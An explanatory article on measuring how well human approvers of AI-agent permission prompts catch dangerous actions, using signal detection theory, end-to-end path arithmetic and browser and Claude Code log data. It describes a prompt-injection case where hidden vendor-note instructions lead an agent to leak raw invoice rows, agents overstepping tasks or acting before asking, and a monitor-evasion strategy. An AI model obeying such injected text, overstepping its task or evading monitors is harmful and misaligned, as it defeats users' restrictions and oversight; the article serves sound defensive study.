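# How to test oversight systems that depend on a human approver

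## What a human gate is and how its reliability is measured

A human gate is a point in a process where a person decides whether an action goes ahead. That person is the approver, whatever their job title. Organisations tend to put gates where an automatic check might let something harmful through and where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo.

Gates of this kind have spread with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that run commands, edit files and send messages. Before a risky step, the agent shows its user a permission prompt and waits for a click. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calls this the standard safety pattern for agents. Software frameworks supply the pause, but according to Turan, developers usually decide by intuition which actions should trigger it. In an older case, an employee receives an email that seems to come from the payroll office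 and asks for a password. The employee can comply, ignore it or report it, and that choice determines how far the phishing attack (a fraud by impersonation) gets. At an airport, an officer has seconds to look at the X-ray image of a bag and either clear it or send it for a further search.

A dangerous case is a request, message or item that the gate should stop. An auditor can quickly confirm that a gate exists, but that is little evidence of how many dangerous cases it stops. Sometimes the approver never sees the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. An attentive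 person could approve the request, because the tool is allowed, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. The agent may also ask too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent has already done something irreversible before asking, the prompt is only a notification and the approver controls nothing.

Approvers often say yes to actions that overstep an agent's task. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 96 of 238 such actions (40%) when shown permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to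 the files. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) ties the word "effective" to human involvement that has a tangible good effect on outcomes, so measuring effectiveness in this sense requires counting outcomes.

### The four possible outcomes

An approver can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action. Their 240 decisions came out like this:

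| | Dangerous request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Approver refuses | 54 catches | 10 false alarms |
| Approver approves | 66 misses | 110 correct approvals |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous cases that the approver stops, here 54 of 120, or 45%. The rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the approver stops, here 10 of 120, or 8.3%. Prevalence is the share of all cases reaching the gate that are dangerous. The researchers set it at 50%, but it is usually far lower in live work, and people can search differently when dangerous cases are rare.

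Neither rate means much alone, because an approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so Hossain and colleagues reported both. Another 20 of their volunteers used a redesigned prompt that quoted the user's original restriction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. They caught 76% of dangerous requests but also refused 14% of harmless ones. The new prompt may have helped them tell the two kinds apart, or it may only have made them warier.

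Filling in such a table requires first deciding which column each case belongs in, and that can be the hardest part. Turan had three language-model "reviewers" with different temperaments label 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Simulated reviewers are a weak proxy for people, but these disagreed, as one would expect, about how much risk to tolerate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe the same problem with unfair AI outputs, where nobody can score how well an overseer detects unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness.

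### Signal detection theory

Psychologists developed a way to separate discernment from wariness in studies of perception, where a listener might report a faint tone because of good hearing or because of a habit of saying yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the method. Suppose every request arouses some suspicion in the approver. Dangerous requests usually arouse more than harmless ones, but both kinds vary, so their bell curves overlap. The approver refuses any request that arouses suspicion above a certain threshold. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests above that threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Raising the catch rate while cutting false alarms requires reducing the overlap.

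Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(15%) is about −1.04. A d′ of 0 means that the approver cannot tell dangerous from harmless at all. The criterion, c, gives the position of the line:

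c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Its zero point is where the two curves cross. A positive c means that the approver leans towards approving, a negative c towards refusing. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, so anyone comparing studies should check which way c runs.)

Applying the formulas to the pooled counts from the agent experiment gives a d′ of about 1.26 and a c of 0.75 for the conventional prompt, and a d′ of about 1.77 and a c of 0.19 for the redesigned one. So with the redesigned prompt, people probably both discriminated better and became readier to refuse. But the groups were small and the analysis was exploratory. A plain chronological log of the agent's steps also produced most of the gain.

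Suppose a gate handles 10,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. Two approvers each review all of them, and each refuses 300.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests stopped (of 20) | 18 | 3 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 9,980) | 282 | 297 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| False alarm rate | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| d′ | about 3.2 | about 0.85 |
| c | about 0.3 | about 1.5 |

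The approval rate is the easiest figure to get from a gate's log, but it is 97% for both people. Someone who refused 300 requests at random would also have a 97% approval rate, and would stop 0.6 dangerous requests on average. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. A decides 97.2% of cases correctly and B 96.9%, while a person who approved everything without reading would score 99.8%.

A and B refuse equally often but have very different values of c, because c is measured from the crossing point. Both draw their line about 1.9 standard deviations above the typical harmless request. Dangerous requests look very different from harmless ones to A, so the line sits near the crossing point. They look much alike to B, so the same line sits far past the crossing point, above most of the dangerous requests.

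How much this matters depends on how much harm each error does. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 units for letting a forbidden action through and 1 for needlessly interrupting a safe one, a ratio chosen by judgement. With these penalties, A's errors total 382 units and B's total 1,147. Approving everything would total 1,000, so by this measure the organisation would do better to remove the gate than to staff it with B.

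The two measures also point to different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their criterion shifts, and the remedies employers adopted would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see the faults. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) reports two online experiments in which participants behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because their ability to detect phishing was limited. Even so, *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) found a greater net benefit in shifting people's response bias than in raising their sensitivity. That result may not apply to a gate where every needless refusal halts a colleague's work.

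### Where d′ misleads

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Yes-or-no decisions alone cannot show whether they are, and in baggage screening they seem not to be. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, gave 31 airport officers 128 images, half with a prohibited item. The officers worked as usual for half of the images; for the other half, they were told to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten officers who barely changed how often they refused bags. Among the rest, the stricter rule raised the catch rate for items familiar from training from 79% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%.

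An instruction to be stricter should leave sensitivity alone, but d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. A real loss of ability is an unlikely explanation: the officers took longer over each image, and eye tracking found no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item. More likely, dangerous bags vary more than harmless ones, since some weapons are obvious and others are not. Sterchi and colleagues prefer a measure that allows for this:

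d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the dangerous one. With s set to 0.6, the officers' score hardly moved (2.03 and 2.08). For X-ray work, Sterchi and colleagues advise reporting d_a with s at 0.5 alongside d′. That value would need checking before anyone used it for permission prompts, but in both settings a small drop in d′ is poor evidence that people have become worse at the job if they have also started refusing more of everything. Approvers A and B still have very different scores on either measure.

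In a small test, an approver may stop every dangerous case. The catch rate is then 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. One common fix, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the totals of dangerous and safe requests. With this correction, an approver who refused 300 of the 10,000 requests, including all 20 dangerous ones, would have a d′ of about 3.9. Since that figure depends partly on the correction, a test report should give the raw counts too.

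### Habituation, automation bias and ecological validity

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a signal that a person sees repeatedly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured it with brain scans. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a security warning, then fell further with each repeat. Warnings that changed their appearance caused less habituation. Reduced visual processing doesn't show that a person missed a warning, but it helps explain how they could. Habituation also tends to reverse, at least partly, when the signal stops for a while, so a test that shows rested people a handful of prompts may overstate their reliability.

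Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It produces errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation. In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, and half of them had a computer aid that monitored the systems and recommended actions (Aviation Today, 2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only the instruments did better than those with the aid. Trained pilots might have performed differently, but a person reading a permission prompt that includes the agent's own reasons for the action is in much the same position as the students with the aid.

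Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in real work. People who know that a study is about phishing look for it in their messages, which few do during normal work. The wording of the task also matters. Canfield and colleagues found that people performed differently when judging whether an email was phishing than when deciding what to do with it. Only deciding what to do resembles the decision at the gate.

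### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work itself erodes an approver's d′, which so far we have treated as something the approver brings to the gate. They say that current ways of building and deploying agents degrade the abilities that oversight needs. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

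Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow a fast and bulky stream of agent activity, foresee side effects and answer prompts, all at once. Approvals become routine and attention drops, while the user gets less practice at the underlying task. They connect this to the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in on the rare occasions when that is needed. They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even harder.

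One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a running plan. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. The paper replies that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and require the same attention that is running short.

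Some parts of this case are better supported than others. Automation research has documented the loss of skill and awareness for decades. For AI agents in particular, the paper relies on early studies and on developers' accounts of their own boredom, and it presents the training loop as a possibility. Mitchell and colleagues call for empirical research on how oversight degrades in different workplaces. They suggest measures such as tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates hold steady, and planting known errors to see whether the user catches them. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to perform for the metric.

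Signal detection theory would sharpen that research by separating the thesis's two claims. If using agents erodes approvers' expertise, their d′ (ability to tell bad actions from good ones) should fall over months of use, and practicing the task without AI might restore it. If approvers instead grow tired and go along with requests, c (bias toward approving) should rise while d′ stays the same, and breaks or rotation would be more likely to help.

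## Tracing the whole path and setting a pass mark

The catch rate, d′ and c all describe what a person does with a request on the screen. A dangerous action can also get past the gate because no request appears or because the agent carries on despite a refusal. An organisation therefore also needs to measure the end-to-end catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the whole system stops. Testers can work it out by drawing the path a dangerous action would take and counting how many cases get through at each step.

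### Drawing the path

In the invoice example, a user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and hidden instructions led the agent to attach the raw rows. For a human gate to stop that email, four things have to happen:

1. The attempt to send the file triggers a request for approval.
2. The request shows the deciding facts, here the user's restriction and where the file's contents came from.
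3. The approver notices those facts, understands them and refuses.
4. The refusal takes effect, and the auditor never receives the rows.

Suppose sending an email triggers a request but changing a folder's sharing settings does not. The agent could expose the same data without asking anybody, and the miss would not appear in the gate's log. After the approver decides, the agent might try a different tool if it was refused, or the details of an action might change between approval and execution. To guard against such changes, Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes.

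The path should end with a harmful effect in the world. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect occurs, so a proposal that the agent never carries out does not count. Testers should also check whether the agent proposed an unsafe action in the first place. In 120 runs with malicious instructions, one of their agents did so only 58 times. A tester who treated all 120 runs as dangerous actions would credit the gate with stopping 62 actions that the agent never proposed.

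Other gates have similar paths. A phishing report protects colleagues only if someone in the security team reads it and removes the other copies of the email before anyone clicks. An airport officer can send the right bag for a search, and the searcher can still miss the knife.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that 90% of dangerous actions trigger a request, 80% of those requests show the deciding facts, approvers refuse 50% of the requests that do, and 95% of refusals take effect. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions:

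| Step | Success rate | Still on course to be stopped | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action triggers a request | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Request shows the deciding facts | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| Approver refuses | 50% | 360 | 360 |
| Refusal takes effect | 95% | 342 | 18 |

The end-to-end catch rate is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.342, or about 34%. Even if training made the approver perfect, the rate would rise only to 0.90 × 0.80 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%, and almost a third of dangerous actions would still go ahead.

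Each rate in the table applies only to cases that got through the previous step. If testers measured the approvers' 50% on all requests, including those that hid the deciding facts, multiplying by 80% would count the same loss twice. The calculation also assumes that approvers accept every request that lacks the facts, though in practice they would refuse a few for the wrong reasons. If they did so at the 8.3% false alarm rate that volunteers had with a conventional prompt, these refusals would add about 1.4 percentage points.

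The same multiplication shows which repairs would help most. The total would rise from 34% to 43% if every request showed the deciding facts, to 41% if the approvers' catch rate were 60% instead of 50%, to 38% if every dangerous action triggered a request, and to 36% if every refusal blocked the action.

These comparisons hold only if changing one step doesn't affect the others, but a wider trigger may make the approver less reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request until reaching 20%. When the guard sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the numbers mean little outside the model. But they are a good reason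 to measure approvers at the volume of requests the trigger will really produce.

### Cranor's checklist

"The approver refuses" is one line in the table but several events in a person's head. The security researcher Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), provides a checklist for taking it apart. She starts from a model used in research on warnings, in which a message has to reach a person, make sense to them and lead to action. To this she adds capabilities, because systems sometimes demand things that people cannot do, and interference, because an attacker or a fault may block or fake the message. Here are her components, with the questions adapted to a permission prompt:

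| Component | Question for a permission prompt |
|---|---|
| Communication | Is a prompt that halts the work the right form for this hazard, given how severe and how common it is? |
| Impediments: environmental stimuli | What else competes for the approver's attention, including their main task? |
| Impediments: interference | Could an attacker or a fault hide, fake or alter the prompt? |
| Personal variables: demographics and personal characteristics | Who are the approvers? |
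| Personal variables: knowledge and experience | What do they know about the commands and data involved? |
| Intentions: attitudes and beliefs | Do they think the prompt is accurate and deserves attention? |
| Intentions: motivation | What do they gain or lose by checking carefully? |
| Capabilities | Do they have the skills and tools to check? |
| Delivery: attention switch | Do they notice the deciding facts? |
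| Delivery: attention maintenance | Do they read for long enough to take them in? |
| Processing: comprehension | Do they understand what the action would do? |
| Processing: knowledge acquisition | Do they know how to respond? |
| Application: knowledge retention | Do they remember the relevant rule when a case comes up? |
| Application: knowledge transfer | Do they recognise a case unlike the ones in their training? |
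| Behaviour | Do they manage to refuse, and can they tell that it worked? Could an attacker exploit a predictable habit? |

Cranor deliberately left the links between the framework's components vague, since people skip some steps and repeat others. She also said it still needed validation. The framework helps testers find failures but gives no probabilities for the arithmetic.

Her worked example, phishing warnings in the web browsers of the time, shows why the causes of a miss matter. One Internet Explorer warning appeared a few seconds after the page and vanished as soon as the user typed anything, so people filling in a form could dismiss it before noticing it. Some users who saw a warning mistook it for a routine error, like a missing page. One user reasoned that the site couldn't be very dangerous because the browser offered a way to continue. These are failures of attention, comprehension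 and attitudes, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A safe outcome can also hide a failure. Some people in the same research thought that the email was genuine and that the website had a temporary fault, so they kept clicking the link even though the browser blocked the page each time. They were safe when scored by outcome, but they had learned nothing from the warning and would have gone ahead if the block had lifted. Testers can find such cases by asking approvers afterwards what they thought the action would do. Hossain and colleagues scored comprehension as well as decisions, and found that comprehension rose from 57% with the conventional prompt to 82% with the redesigned one. The median decision time also rose, from 16 seconds to 33, which a busy approver might not tolerate.

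Cranor puts the checklist inside a four-step cycle. Designers list the points where security depends on a person, ask whether software could do any of those tasks instead, look for ways the remaining human tasks could fail, and then try to prevent those failures. Repeating the cycle lets a team reconsider an imperfect automatic check that it may have rejected before anyone knew how often people would miss the same cases.

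The agent experiments give a reason to revisit that choice. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that supplies the facts for their redesigned prompt, and it flagged 89.2% of 120 dangerous checkpoints. When the monitor automatically blocked everything it flagged or could not trace, malicious runs that ended in a harmful effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. If the monitor only decided when to show a prompt, and people caught 76% of what it flagged, as the volunteers with the redesigned prompt did, together they would stop about two-thirds of dangerous actions, fewer than the monitor would stop by blocking them outright. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different sets of cases. Still, a person who reviews only what an accurate monitor flags can only lower the catch rate, so adding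 that person is justified only if they approve legitimate work the monitor would have blocked. The researchers suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence.

### Why a second approver helps less than expected

If one approver misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another and let either of them refuse. Two people who each miss 30% of dangerous cases would jointly miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% if their misses were independent. They rarely will be, because both read the same prompt and have probably had the same training. With a miss rate m for each person and a correlation r between their misses,

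joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If the two people's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of cases, more than twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent. At a correlation of 1, the second person catches nothing that the first missed.

In the earlier example, where each approver misses half of the cases, adding a second approver would raise the end-to-end catch rate from 34% to 51% if the two approvers' misses were independent, but only to 43% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The organisation could reach the same 43% with one approver by including the deciding facts in every request.

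Besides making correlated misses, people may check less when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Each did three tasks at once, one of which was to check an automatic system's diagnoses against the raw data. People working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 of 144 diagnoses, while those who believed a partner was doing the same checks fully checked 84.6. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125.0, not significantly more than one person alone.

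Two people who each checked 84.6 diagnoses at random would cover about 119 between them, so the pairs' checks did not overlap much more than chance would predict. The loss came from each person checking less. The automatic system never failed during the experiment, so the result shows how much people checked, not whether they would have caught errors.

A later experiment, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), had more encouraging results. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in 10% of images. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 70.9% between them, but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The pairs' detection rate was higher than the 63.7% expected from two independent solo searchers.

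The pairs seem to do better than they would if their members' misses were independent, but that is because the members happened to do better individually than the solo searchers, by a margin that was not statistically significant. Using the members' own results, independence predicts about 72.6%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.07 between their misses. In this task, a miss probably depended mostly on where someone happened to look. A permission prompt that leaves out the deciding fact will mislead both of its readers, so their misses should be much more correlated.

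Cymek then showed second inspectors marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but were actually scripted to be highly reliable. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter of the experiment the marks stopped, leaving nine targets for the second inspectors to find unaided. They found 3.05 on average, about the same as people working alone (3.21), so they still had value as a backup despite their shorter searches.

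Cymek suggests that workload may explain why loafing was severe in the chemical plant but mild here, since the image searchers had only one task. A developer who answers prompts while doing other work seems more like the plant operator.

Hospital staff can follow a two-person rule without making independent checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses double-checked more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The evidence on double-checking in general is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier review, found 13 studies of very uneven quality, only three of them randomised.

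The nursing review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. A second approver could likewise decide before seeing the first one's verdict. To measure what the second approver adds, testers should give both approvers the same seeded cases and count the ones that both miss. An automatic filter and a human approver working together may also miss the same cases.

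### Accidents and opponents

Cranor's framework deals mainly with people who mean no harm, and she notes that threat modelling, the systematic study of what an attacker could do, may be better at finding the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Testers need both approaches, because what a catch rate means depends on whether the dangerous action came from an attacker.

An agent that misreads instructions will make some mistakes often and others rarely. Testers can sample those mistakes, and the average catch rate is a fair forecast as long as the agent and its work stay much the same. But an opponent can choose the actions the gate is worst at stopping. Suppose a gate stops 95% of dangerous actions in nine categories and 20% in a tenth. It stops 87.5% of accidents if they fall evenly across the ten categories, but only 20% of attacks by someone who has discovered the tenth. Opponents can also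 try again. If a gate stops 90% of attempts, an attacker with ten independent tries has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor against a strategy designed to evade it and against gaps in the records of the agent's activity, which can arise by accident. The evasion strategy cut the number of multi-step violations the monitor detected from 69 to 60 out of 80, and raised the number of malicious runs that ended in harm from 6 to 12 out of 120. The gaps reduced detection more, to 51 out of 80, but harm rose only to 8 runs because the gate blocked whatever it could not trace. This blocking also meant that the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks. The researchers fixed the evasion strategy in advance, whereas a live opponent could keep adjusting it.

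An organisation should set two standards. For accidents, it can use the average catch rate, weighted by how often each kind of accident occurs. For attacks, it needs the lowest catch rate among the categories a capable attacker can find, and a limit on the number of attempts before somebody investigates.

### Choosing the pass mark

A pass mark should start from how much harm the organisation can accept. If it expects 20 dangerous actions a year and can tolerate one getting through, the end-to-end catch rate has to be at least 95%. In the example above, even a perfect approver could not achieve that, because the other steps cap the system at 68%. If all four steps were equally reliable, each would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

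The pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms, which can be just as hard to meet. In the study of agent prompts, volunteers approved 103 of 120 harmless requests with the redesigned prompt and 105 of 120 with the chronological log. Despite this small gap, the 95% interval around the adjusted difference ran from a loss of 10.9 percentage points to a gain of 7.5, so Hossain and colleagues declined to claim that the new prompt kept legitimate approvals within five points of the log. Testers should set such margins before they see any results.

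### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the limit for the approver's step is a 5% miss rate, and approvers catch all 60 seeded cases in a test. If their true miss rate were 5%, the probability of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 4.9% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When there are no misses, 3 divided by the number of trials approximates this upper bound. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a miss.

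A rule that allows no misses is also hard on good approvers. The smallest test that can establish a miss rate below 5% has 59 cases, and people who truly miss only 1% would fail it 45% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses and still give the same assurance:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

With 153 cases and three misses allowed, the same approvers would fail only about 7% of the time.

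All of these figures assume independent trials. Fifteen answers from one person are not independent, because a careless approver tends to be careless repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective trials = (approvers × cases each) / (1 + (cases each − 1) × r)

where r is now the correlation between one person's answers. For 20 approvers with 15 cases each and a correlation of 0.1, that is 300 / 2.4 = 125. A clean run of 300 would seem to show a miss rate below 1%, but with 125 effective trials the limit is about 2.4%.

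Recruiting more people is usually better than giving each person more cases. Sixty approvers with five cases each also produce 300 answers, worth about 214 independent trials. The answers of twenty approvers can never be worth more than 200 independent trials, however many cases they see. Testers have to estimate the correlation from a pilot or an earlier study, because they can't estimate it from a test in which nobody misses anything. The formula is also only approximate when misses are rare.

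Test cases also cluster. Hossain and colleagues drew their volunteers' cases from a fixed bank of scenarios, so their analysis accounted for repeated scenarios and repeated answers from the same person. They also warn that their monitor's 240 checkpoints should not count as 240 separate attacks, because they were variations on a few templates.

Testers can measure the end-to-end rate directly by starting harmless imitations at the first step and recording where each one ends up. This avoids multiplying four uncertain estimates, but fewer cases reach the later steps. With the rates in the example, testers would have to start about 84 cases to get 60 informative requests to an approver.

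### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is the main provision on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components in certain products, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

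The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The first three steps on the path concern the approver's understanding, and the last two concern whether the approver can refuse and whether the refusal takes effect.

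These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

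Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. "Separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion.

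Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how well the overseer performs. It sets no minimum catch rate or limit on false alarms, and it does not require a test with known answers. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still miss half of the dangerous cases, so an organisation could provide everything the article lists without knowing whether its gate works. More specific requirements may still come, because the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying this part of the Act and the supporting technical standards are late.

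## Reading the logs of a live gate

Most gates already keep some record of what people approved and refused. These logs take little effort to collect, and they describe people doing their real work outside any test. The most useful logs record the kind of action, the answer, the time the approver took and how many requests came earlier in the session. They should also include actions that went ahead without a request and approvals that somebody later reversed. But logs don't normally record which requests were dangerous.

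### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Both posts promote auto mode, in which a language model checks risky actions in the user's place, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the weakness of manual approval.

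The refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% between the two posts. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the users who refused most often may have switched to auto mode.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do say no when they dislike a proposal. The rejection rate is weaker evidence about how they read command prompts, because users may reject a harmless plan as the wrong way to build a feature, whereas most commands are small steps in work they have asked for.

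The approval rate depends on three quantities that the log doesn't contain:

refusal rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

When dangerous requests are rare, an approver's catch rate hardly affects their overall approval rate, so the hypothetical approvers A and B could both approve 97% of requests despite very different catch rates.

A high approval rate is more informative when dangerous requests are common, because the catch rate can't exceed the refusal rate divided by the fraction of requests that are dangerous. If 10% of requests are dangerous and people refuse only 3% of all requests, they catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

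### Permission given in advance

Users can also give permission in advance, so no prompt appears. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent writes, which is nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with almost unlimited permissions could be 48% or about 24%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

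The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person. If a quarter of dangerous actions occurred in sessions without prompts or any other check, the overall catch rate could not exceed 75%, however careful the approvers were.

Standing permissions also distort the approval rate. A developer who refuses three of 100 prompts has an approval rate of 97%. If the developer then writes a rule allowing 60 routine commands that they always approved, the same three refusals come out of 40 prompts. The approval rate drops to 92.5%, although the developer's judgement hasn't changed.

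Weinberger and Felt found a similar effect in a field experiment on web browsers (*A Week to Remember*, 2016). They randomly assigned Chrome users to different rules for how long the browser kept a decision to ignore a security warning about a site. People heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome discarded the decision on restarting, and 75% when it kept the decision for three months. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because people no longer had to override the same warning repeatedly. But people who see fewer false alarms may also take the remaining warnings more seriously.

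Weinberger and Felt also looked for signs that people had changed their minds. Their "regret rate" is the share of people who overrode a warning, saw it again after their saved decision expired, and then turned back. It was 16% when Chrome discarded decisions on restarting and 26% when it kept them for three months. Google chose one week, which had raised the share of heeded warnings to 70% with a regret rate of 21%.

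The researchers acknowledge that the measure is crude. It counts someone who leaves the page because of a distraction as having regretted the earlier choice. At a permission gate, similar signs of regret would be a user stopping the agent just after approving an action, restoring the old version of a file or deleting a standing rule. Any of these could also mean that the action was harmless but the result was poor.

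### What browser logs showed

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

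These rates are out of date. Weinberger and Felt found that people clicked through only about 28% of Chrome's SSL warnings after Chrome redesigned them and began remembering users' decisions for a week, and that figure is itself more than a decade old. The study is still a good guide to what a click-through rate can mean.

The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of known bad sites that was almost always right, so nearly every warning was a dangerous case and nearly every click-through was a miss. The catch rates were therefore roughly 77% to 93%, though only for sites on the list. We can calculate these rates from the logs because someone had already identified the dangerous sites.

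SSL warnings were not based on such a list. A browser usually can't tell an attack from a badly configured server, so a click-through might be a serious mistake or a correct judgement that the warning was a false alarm. Approvals of permission prompts are ambiguous in the same way.

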